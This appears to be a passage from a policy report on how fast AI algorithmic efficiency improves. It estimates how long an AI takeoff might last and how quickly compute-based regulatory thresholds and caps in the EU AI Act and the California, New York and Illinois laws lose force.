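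The efficiency doubling time affects both the starting pace in this calculation and the estimate of r. Forethought sets the starting pace by dividing the recent doubling time of software by the speed-up from automation. It estimates r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Forethought began with Erdil and Besiroglu's 9-month doubling and, after several adjustments, estimated r at about 3. It then switched to Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling, because their method fixes a target performance and so better represents a period when developers cannot scale up their hardware. This change alone cut r to 1.7. Allowing for gains getting harder by 2030 lowered it to 1.2.

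The next table shows how much the second effect adds. It gives the time software takes to double 12 times after AI has fully automated research, assuming an 8x speed-up, constant compute and no ceiling on gains. In the central case, Forethought treats a 6-month doubling time for training efficiency as a 3-month doubling time for software, because a more capable model is worth more than a second copy of the old one. The same conversion gives software doubling times of 9 months in the slow case and 1.5 months in the fast case.

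| Returns to research | Slow case | Central case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|---|
| r is 1.2 in every case | 11 months | 3.7 months | 1.9 months |
| r changes in proportion to the efficiency rate (0.4, 1.2, 2.4) | 10.6 years | 3.7 months | 1.3 months |

When r is fixed, a sixfold difference in doubling time produces a sixfold difference in takeoff duration. When r changes with the efficiency rate, the difference in duration is about a hundredfold. The second row assumes research effort has grown equally fast in all three cases, so a forecaster who thinks efficiency improved slowly because laboratories put less effort into it has no reason to lower r. The slow case's 10.6 years is also too long if physical compute keeps growing. Twelve doublings of software add about 1.8 OOM of effective compute, which physical growth of 4x a year would supply on its own in three years.

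Forethought's headline result avoids part of this problem by measuring progress in years at the recent pace. Forethought gives about a 60% chance that better software alone will compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it will compress more than ten. It assumes that software and compute contributed equally to recent progress, so software alone must make six years' worth of progress to match three years of overall progress. At 8 times the old speed, with r at 1, this takes nine months at any doubling time. But training efficiency would improve 16-fold in those nine months in the slow case, about 4,000-fold in the central case and nearly 17 million-fold in the fast case. The headline result can therefore hold across the credible range of doubling times, but it is a poor guide to how capable AI would become.

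### Why published durations differ

In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated a median of about one year from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. They first estimated how long each step would take human researchers without AI, then how much AI would speed up the work.

| Step | Human researchers alone (median) | Speed-up from AI, start to end of the step |
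|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no delay | 5x to 25x |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25x to 250x |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to general superintelligence | 95 years | 250x to 2,000x |

The medians add up to more than a century of human research, which AI completes in about a year in the forecast. If a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, superintelligence follows in April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to after 2100. The forecast assumes no growth in training compute. The first human-only time is estimated by direct judgment, without an efficiency doubling time, so a reader cannot simply substitute a different rate.

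The December 2025 model gives a slower takeoff even though it includes growth in compute. With Lifland's settings, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance of doing so in under three years. Lifland raised these estimates to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

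Most of the difference between the two forecasts comes from the returns to research. In the *AI 2027* forecast, each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the newer model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only research taste improves, meaning the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The developers looked at how quickly AI moved through the human range on other skills and concluded that research taste would improve more slowly than they had assumed. Doublings still get faster in 38% of simulations. According to Kwa's notes, the growth rate of software efficiency could also stretch takeoff beyond 6.5 years, though it largely cancels out of the automated coder's date.

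Takeoff estimates also differ because they use different milestones. Davidson gives a 25% chance of a takeoff under a year when he counts tasks in the whole economy, but only 10% when he counts tasks in AI research. AI research will probably be automated earlier, so its takeoff starts while AI is weaker and progress is slower. Lowering Davidson's median training requirement from 10^36 FLOP to 10^31 raises his chance of a takeoff under a year from 25% to 40%, so Crox's lower requirement also points towards a faster takeoff.

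| Forecast | Start | End | Median | Chance of under a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI that could do all of them | about 3 years | 25% |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | about 1 year | about 50% |
| Lifland's model output, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | about 5 years | 26% |
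| Lifland's own view, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 2 years | 30% |
| Kokotajlo's own view, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 1.5 years | not given |

Lifland repeated the 2-year median in AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview published in August but recorded earlier that year. He also warned against estimating the time between two milestones by subtracting their median arrival dates. His medians for the automated coder and for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years. Each distribution has a long tail of late dates, which pushes the medians further apart than the typical gap.

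The AI Futures Project revised its takeoff model in August 2026. It added the time developers need to train a new model before they can benefit from better algorithms, which reduced the chance of a very fast takeoff. New tests of research taste led Lifland to assume that AI improves at it somewhat faster, which had the opposite effect. Forethought had tried a similar allowance for retraining and its results barely changed, but its estimate of the initial speed-up already included training time.

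### Years or decades

The weaker claim that takeoff will last years rather than decades holds in all three cases when physical compute grows 4x a year. Even with no further efficiency gains, the 4 OOM gap would close in 6.6 years. If takeoff begins after physical growth has slowed to 1.25x a year, however, the slow case takes 13.4 years without help from AI. To bring that under ten years, AI would have to speed up efficiency gains by a factor of about 1.5 on average. This is within the range Davidson expects at the very start of takeoff, so the claim probably holds in the slow case too. It fails if physical growth is slow and efficiency stops improving, since the gap would then take 41 years to close.

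Davidson gives a 20% chance to a takeoff longer than ten years, and Lifland put his 80th percentile at ten years or a bit more. A takeoff that long is hard to get in Davidson's model unless training AGI with 2020 algorithms would have taken at least 10^38 FLOP, the requirement in Cotra's long-horizon anchor. In the August revision, Halstead thought that accounting for AI's help with chip research would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely.

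All these durations describe what AI could do. Davidson expects AI that follows its developers' intentions to take about ten years to go from use in 20% of economic tasks to use in more than 95%. Regulation, workers' resistance and caution about handing over decisions would cause much of the delay. Faster efficiency gains would do little to shorten it, so takeoff measured by use could last a decade even in the fast case.

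### Whether earlier arrival means faster takeoff

Many forecasters expect shorter timelines to go with faster takeoff. If they disagree only about the efficiency doubling time, this follows because a shorter doubling time closes the gaps before and during takeoff sooner. A compute slowdown produces the same pattern. In the central case, takeoff without AI's help lasts 3.3 years if it begins while physical compute is growing 4x a year, and 5.7 years if it begins after growth has fallen to 1.25x.

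The pattern also appears in the AI Futures Model. Among simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35% have doublings that speed up at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*'s median case, compared with 17% of all simulations. Some of this link comes from the developers' assumption that AI that improves quickly at coding also tends to improve quickly at research taste. To test the effect of the starting date, one developer delayed the automated coder to about the beginning of 2040 in two different ways. Takeoff took four years and two months both times, and he attributed the slow pace mainly to slower growth in compute by then.

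The link can reverse if forecasters disagree about the size of the takeoff gap. Suppose two forecasters agree on how much compute AGI needs, but one thinks AI able to speed up research needs almost as much. That forecaster expects a short takeoff but a later AGI, because AI starts helping with research later. In Davidson's model, narrowing the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years delays AGI by three years.

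Kokotajlo doubts the link for another reason. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, he suggests that if AGI arrives late, developers will have accumulated vast amounts of compute, and the first methods to reach AGI will probably use compute inefficiently, leaving a lot of room for rapid improvement. For example, suppose stockpiled chips let a developer increase training compute 50-fold at the start of a late takeoff, after which physical compute grows only 1.25x a year. The jump supplies 1.7 of the 4 OOM. Without AI's help, the late takeoff lasts 7.7 years in the slow case, compared with 5.0 for a takeoff that begins before the slowdown. In the central case both last 3.3 years, and in the fast case the late takeoff is shorter, at 1.8 years compared with 2.2.

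## How long compute thresholds and limits keep working

Governments already use training compute to decide which AI developers to regulate, so the efficiency doubling time also affects how long some laws work as intended. Regulators can use a compute threshold to catch every model with a dangerous capability, or to identify the developers at the frontier. Some proposals also aim to slow progress by capping how much compute anyone may use. Efficiency gains undermine these aims at different speeds, so a rule can stop serving one aim and still serve another.

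### The thresholds in law

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in a category of models that pose systemic risk. Under the current text of the law, the European Commission can also put a model below this threshold in the category if its capabilities or impact are equivalent (European Commission, *Article 51*). A developer whose model is above the threshold can contest the classification with evidence about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

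California, New York and Illinois all use a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. California's law, SB 53, covers anyone who has trained or begun training a general-purpose model with more than that amount, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, counts the compute for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Illinois also counts later modifications to a model, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

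An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so about 11,600 of them running at full speed for 100 days would perform 10^26 operations. About 1,160 could perform 10^25 in that time, and about 116 could perform 10^24.

### How long a fixed threshold catches a capability

Suppose a capability takes R FLOP to train today and the threshold is H. After t years, better algorithms have cut the requirement to R × 10^(−et), where e is the growth of efficiency in OOM a year. The threshold stops catching the capability when this equals H, so

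threshold lifetime = log10(R / H) / e

If R is already below H, the threshold never covers the capability. The table gives the lifetime for different starting margins. Its last column is the stress case, in which efficiency doubles every 2 months.

| Today's requirement divided by the threshold | Slow case | Central case | Fast case | Stress case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 months | 6 months | 3 months | 2 months |
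| 10 | 5.0 years | 1.7 years | 10 months | 7 months |
| 100 | 10.0 years | 3.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 | 14.9 years | 5.0 years | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |

A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would therefore take 10^24 FLOP after 10.0 years in the slow case, 3.3 years in the central case and 1.7 years in the fast case. The fast case is more plausible here than in forecasts of new capabilities, because how long a threshold or limit keeps working depends on catch-up progress.

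If efficiency doubles every 18, 6 or 3 months, lowering a threshold tenfold makes it last 5.0 years, 1.7 years or 10 months longer. The largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4, used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. The compute needed to match Grok 4's ability would fall below the American threshold 3.5 years, 1.2 years or 7 months after its release, and below the European one after 8.5, 2.8 or 1.4 years.

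We can compare these predictions with released models. Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute alongside scores on its Capabilities Index (ECI).

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | Thresholds exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | EU |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 | none |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 | EU |
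| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 | EU and American states |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | EU |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | none |

GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold. Within 21 months, DeepSeek-V3 had passed GPT-4's score with about a sixth of the compute, far below that threshold. That implies an efficiency doubling time of at most 8 months, because DeepSeek-V3 outscored GPT-4 and other models may have matched GPT-4 sooner.

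The comparison with Grok 4 is more extreme. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched its score less than seven months later with 86 times less compute. Even the fast case predicted only a fivefold saving. Algorithms surely did not improve 86-fold. xAI probably got less capability from its compute than other developers did, and Epoch AI marks its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative. Still, the American threshold covers Grok 4 and misses two models that score about as well or slightly better. OpenAI would still count as a frontier developer if any of its other models had crossed 10^26, but its duties for GPT-5 would depend on an uncertain estimate of compute.

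### Revising a threshold

Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. The Commission can therefore lower the threshold as efficiency improves, without a new law.

The European Commission might instead raise the threshold. Its *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of answers on the Act, says the Commission may update the threshold so that it continues to single out the most advanced models. That would require raising it as the largest training runs grow, whereas continuing to catch a fixed capability would require lowering it as algorithms improve. The next table shows where a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would be after two years under each policy if the largest runs keep growing 5x a year.

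| Policy | Slow case | Central case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the largest runs | 2.5 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^27 |
| Follow a fixed capability | 4.0 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| Ratio between the two | 63 | 400 | 6,400 |

The gap between the two thresholds grows as fast as effective compute, so no single number can serve both purposes for long, even in the slow case. A regulator who wants to serve both needs two rules, perhaps one that sets heavy duties at the frontier and one that sets light reporting duties far below it.

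California's review process seems designed mainly for the growing number of large models. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the yearly review as an answer to "scope creep", in which more and more models cross the threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites unnamed analysts who expect about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, up from a handful today. That growth would put lawmakers under pressure to raise the threshold, and a higher threshold would stop catching any given capability sooner. The California Legislature also saw the opposite danger, writing in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may later pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation.

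SB 53 will be slow to change. California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, and then every year, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. Only the Legislature can act on them, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. An earlier draft let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, but lawmakers removed this power, according to the California Assembly. SB 1047, the 2024 bill that SB 53 replaced, would have allowed faster changes by letting a state agency update the bill's definition of a covered model from 2027, according to amendments described by the California Assembly. The governor vetoed it, arguing that any framework for regulating AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself".

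The first recommendations under SB 53 are due 15 months after the law passed in September 2025. In that time, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls 1.8-fold in the slow case, 5.7-fold in the central case and 32-fold in the fast case. If the Legislature took another year to act, it would fall 2.8-fold, 23-fold and about 500-fold in total. A yearly review could keep up with slow efficiency gains, but with fast ones the threshold would be badly out of date by the time lawmakers changed it. New York's yearly reports, which can also recommend updates to the law, do not start until January 2028.

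### Whether the biggest spenders stay ahead

A threshold that no longer catches every capable model may still identify the developers who reach new capabilities first. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why it should. They write the performance p of a model as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money invested in compute, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Hardware improvements shift f_h and better algorithms shift f_a. Both have an access effect (a given performance costs less) and a performance effect (a given budget buys more performance). The access effect cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Through the performance effect, anyone who kept spending $1,000 over those years could train a better model.

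If all developers have the same algorithms and chips, the one that spends the most is always ahead, however fast efficiency improves. The doubling time determines only how soon the others reach the leader's earlier performance. The leader's advantage is therefore robust to the doubling time, under assumptions that Pilz and colleagues spell out. The advantage shrinks if performance hits a ceiling, as it did for recognising handwritten digits, where programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. It disappears if the leader publishes its model's parameters or someone steals them. Some dangerous capabilities may also need little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP, a millionth of the American threshold, and similar tools might help someone design a biological weapon.

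The less compute the followers have, the longer the lead lasts. If a follower has 1/k of the leader's training compute, and the leader's compute grows by p OOM a year, the follower trails by log10(k) / (p + e) years. The table assumes equal access to algorithms and 5x growth in the leader's compute.

| Follower's training compute | Slow case | Central case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the leader's | 13 months | 9 months | 6 months |
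| A hundredth of the leader's | 27 months | 18 months | 13 months |

Epoch AI has measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the leading models. For each day from January to late May 2026, it found the best open model and the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average gap between the two dates was four months, or six if the open model must score strictly higher than the model it is catching up with. The average gap in ECI scores was 8 points, about six months of progress at the index's recent pace of 15 points a year.

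Epoch AI gives two limitations, and both suggest that the true gap is wider. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones, and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

A lag of four to six months fits the fast case better than the others. Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of GPT-5's estimated compute, which would put it 14 months behind in the slow case, 10 in the central case and 7 in the fast case. But it came out within six months of GPT-5 and scored almost as well. Followers may also be gaining in ways the model leaves out, such as training on the outputs of better models.

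Open models had nevertheless not caught up with the leading closed models by 2026. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that they lagged by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The newsletter Interconnects attributes this "perpetual catch-up" to closed models continually becoming able to do more valuable tasks. It predicts that open models will stay close behind in coding, where developers can train on public code and check answers automatically.

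Hacking ability matters more to regulators than average scores, and open models' measured lag is slightly longer there. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the best open model it tested in mid-2026, GLM-5.2, trailed the leaders by 4 to 7 months. It matched a model from February 2026 on narrow tasks and one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. The gap had been 6 to 10 months in earlier tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, at 6 to 7 months in October 2026. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

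With these lags, a regulator who watches only the largest developers has perhaps half a year between a dangerous capability appearing and many people having it. Pilz and colleagues call this period critical and want governments to use it. The leading developers could test their models, share what they find, and use the models for defence, for example by finding security flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Using models for defence works less well in fields such as biology, where defending may be much harder than attacking. Half a year is also very little time for protections that need new laws or new laboratory equipment.

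### Whether capping compute slows progress

A cap on training compute would slow progress by stopping the growth of training runs. The larger efficiency's share of the growth in effective compute, the less the cap would slow progress. If physical compute would otherwise have grown 5x a year, the cap would cut the growth of effective compute by 78% in the slow case, 54% in the central case and 37% in the fast case.

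These figures assume that researchers keep improving algorithms at the same pace. But algorithm research also uses compute. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), more compute lets researchers run more experiments. A cap that left too little compute for those experiments would slow efficiency gains too.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute went into the experiments behind 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the operations used in the original paper's experiments and noted the speed of the hardware. The experiments for the transformer, the most important invention on the list, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training,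 because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers only had to check that the code ran well on many chips.

Barnett then calculated which innovations would have been possible under various compute caps. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, would have blocked only about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100 chips. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips probably won't slow it in rival countries either.

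Barnett's method could err in either direction. It leaves out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so real research used more compute than he counted. It also leaves out private research at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But researchers with little compute would run smaller experiments and stop bad ones sooner, so they might have made some of the blocked innovations anyway. He also counts every innovation equally, so losing half of them does not necessarily mean losing half of the efficiency gains.

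If the most important inventions save more compute at larger scale, a cap on run size could also slow efficiency gains without blocking any inventions. Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply that efficiency doubles about every 21 months for a developer that never scales up, compared with every 11 months at the frontier, so a cap might nearly halve the pace.

The next table applies this to a capability that needs 1,000 times as much effective compute as today's largest training run. The cap holds runs at their current size.

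| Policy | Slow case | Central case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 3.3 years | 2.3 years | 1.6 years |
| Cap, efficiency gains unchanged | 14.9 years | 5.0 years | 2.5 years |
| Cap, efficiency gains half as fast | 29.9 years | 10.0 years | 5.0 years |

A cap on compute delays the capability in every case, but the length of the delay varies widely. With unchanged efficiency gains, it ranges from 11 months in the fast case to almost 12 years in the slow case. In the central and fast cases, halving the pace of efficiency gains adds more time than the cap alone, so the effect on research is at least as important as the limit on run size.

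Caps may also restrict research more over time. Barnett found that the number of operations used in experiments has grown about 2.5x a year, excluding experiments that needed almost none. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100 chips. A cap at that level would block about half of these innovations and would be 10 to 100 times lower than the compute used to train frontier models in 2025.

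### Limits agreed between countries

Proposals for international limits range from requiring developers to report large training runs to banning those runs. Barnett describes two ways to enforce a strict cap. Governments could give each developer a budget of operations, such as 10^21 FLOP a month, and have chips or cloud providers track its use. They could instead limit the hardware anyone may own, for example to five H100s, using a chip registry and a way to verify each chip's location.

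The hardware limit is much looser than the monthly budget. Five H100s running at full speed for a year perform about 1.6 × 10^23 operations, 13 times what the monthly budget allows, and a developer can always run the chips for longer. If training a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, a developer with five chips could train it within a year once efficiency has improved about 630-fold. That improvement would take 14.0, 4.7 or 2.3 years, depending on the doubling time. Under the monthly budget, the necessary improvement would take 19.5, 6.5 or 3.3 years. These estimates assume that efficiency keeps improving at today's rate under the limits. Barnett's results suggest that progress would slow, though probably not enough for the limits to last long in the fast case.

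Governments can allow for algorithmic gains in such an agreement by setting the limit far below the dangerous level at the start, which gives the lifetimes in the earlier table. They can also lower the limit on a schedule, but only while inspectors can still find the smaller clusters. If inspectors could reliably detect clusters of a few hundred H100s but nothing smaller, the limit could start at 10^26 FLOP and fall with efficiency gains to about 10^24. That would take 10.0, 3.3 or 1.7 years if efficiency doubles every 18, 6 or 3 months.

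Governments could also restrict research. Barnett suggests combining caps with other measures, such as legal frameworks, and Pilz and colleagues mention moratoria on specific areas of research. This would target the algorithmic progress that weakens compute limits, but it is much harder to enforce than a limit on chips. Inspectors can count chips, whereas some of the innovations on Barnett's list needed almost no computation and could spread in a published paper. Companies have already slowed this spread for commercial reasons. OpenAI described how it built GPT-2 in 2019, but released almost no such details about GPT-4 in 2023.

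Temporary pauses have the same weakness. Pilz and colleagues think a coordinated pause works best while few developers have the dangerous capability, since a long pause gives others time to develop it. If developers stopped training larger models for five years but continued research at the old pace, the compute needed for the capability that prompted the pause would fall about 10-fold in the slow case, 1,000-fold in the central case and a million-fold in the fast case, unless efficiency gains ran out first. A long pause would therefore need controls on many more developers by the end than at the beginning, except in the slow case.

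### Compute as a first filter

A common objection to compute thresholds is that they measure an input to a model, while regulators care about its abilities and the danger it poses. Two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in ability, as a comparison of Grok 4 and GPT-5 suggests, and a capable model may pose little danger if its developer is careful.

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept this. *Training Compute Thresholds* treats compute as an initial filter for picking out models to examine more closely, and considers capability tests and risk estimates as alternatives. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes thresholds as an easy but imperfect way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. Regulators can estimate a training run's compute before it starts, but they can't test a model until it exists.

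Using a compute threshold as a first filter works well when it catches harmless models, because a closer review can clear them. It works less well when it misses dangerous models, because those don't get that review. Efficiency gains cause more dangerous models to be missed but don't affect how many harmless ones are caught. The European rule partly corrects for this by letting the Commission classify smaller models, but the Commission must first learn that such a model exists.

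Developers can also shift compute from training to use by letting a model reason for longer on each problem. In GATE's example, 100 times more runtime compute replaces a tenfold increase in training compute. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today could fall below a 10^24 threshold after 5.0, 1.7 or 0.8 years, half the original lifetimes. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* cautions that the rate may differ between tasks. New York's definition counts compute for reinforcement learning, so it includes the extra training that makes models reason well but not the compute used when people run them.

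Extra runtime compute makes every answer more expensive, so a developer that relies on it would need a lot of computing power to serve many users. Oversight of large data centres would still reveal that demand. Pilz and colleagues argue that controlling access to large clusters lets governments respond quickly to harm from widely deployed models, however much they cost to train. Cloud providers could check who their customers are and cut off dangerous services. Such oversight may last longer than training thresholds, though it would not stop a small group that needs only a few answers from a capable model.

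### Revenue, spending and scheduled thresholds

A test based on a developer's revenue doesn't weaken as algorithms improve, because a company with $500 million in sales is still large however quickly efficiency doubles. In 2026, New York replaced a compute test with this revenue test for deciding which developers have the heaviest duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois uses the same figure and was the first state to require an annual independent audit of the companies above it, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

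But all three states apply the revenue test only to developers that have already crossed the compute threshold. The laws would not cover a company with billions in revenue that reached a dangerous capability with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and had never trained a larger model. The revenue test exempts small companies, but the compute threshold still determines how long the law covers a given capability. For the revenue test to keep working as efficiency improves, lawmakers would have to apply it to developers below the compute threshold too. Even then, it would miss a well-funded start-up with no sales.

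A spending threshold stops covering a given capability sooner than a compute threshold does, because cheaper chips and better algorithms both reduce the cost of training. An earlier version of the RAISE Act, described in Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. If chip performance per dollar doubles every two years and algorithmic efficiency doubles every 18, 6 or 3 months, a capability that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $100 million after 2.8 years, 1.3 years or 9 months, respectively. A compute threshold with the same tenfold margin would last 5.0 years, 1.7 years or 10 months.

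A clause in the same bill covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. Because this limit is 20 times lower, the clause would last 3.7, 1.7 or 1.0 years longer on the same assumptions. It targets one of the fastest ways to catch up, but a regulator would have to prove that a developer trained its model on another's outputs.

The remaining option is to write a falling threshold into the law, for example one that drops fourfold every year to match the central case. After three years, this threshold would be 64 times too high if efficiency had improved at the fast rate, and would miss most of the models it was meant to cover. If efficiency had improved at the slow rate, it would be 16 times too low and would burden developers whose models posed little risk. Regulators could avoid guessing by testing models every few months for the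 capability they fear and setting the threshold just below the least compute used to train any model that has it. This would measure catch-up progress directly, but the threshold would fall only after a developer had already trained a dangerous model below it, and the method would work only if developers disclosed their training compute.
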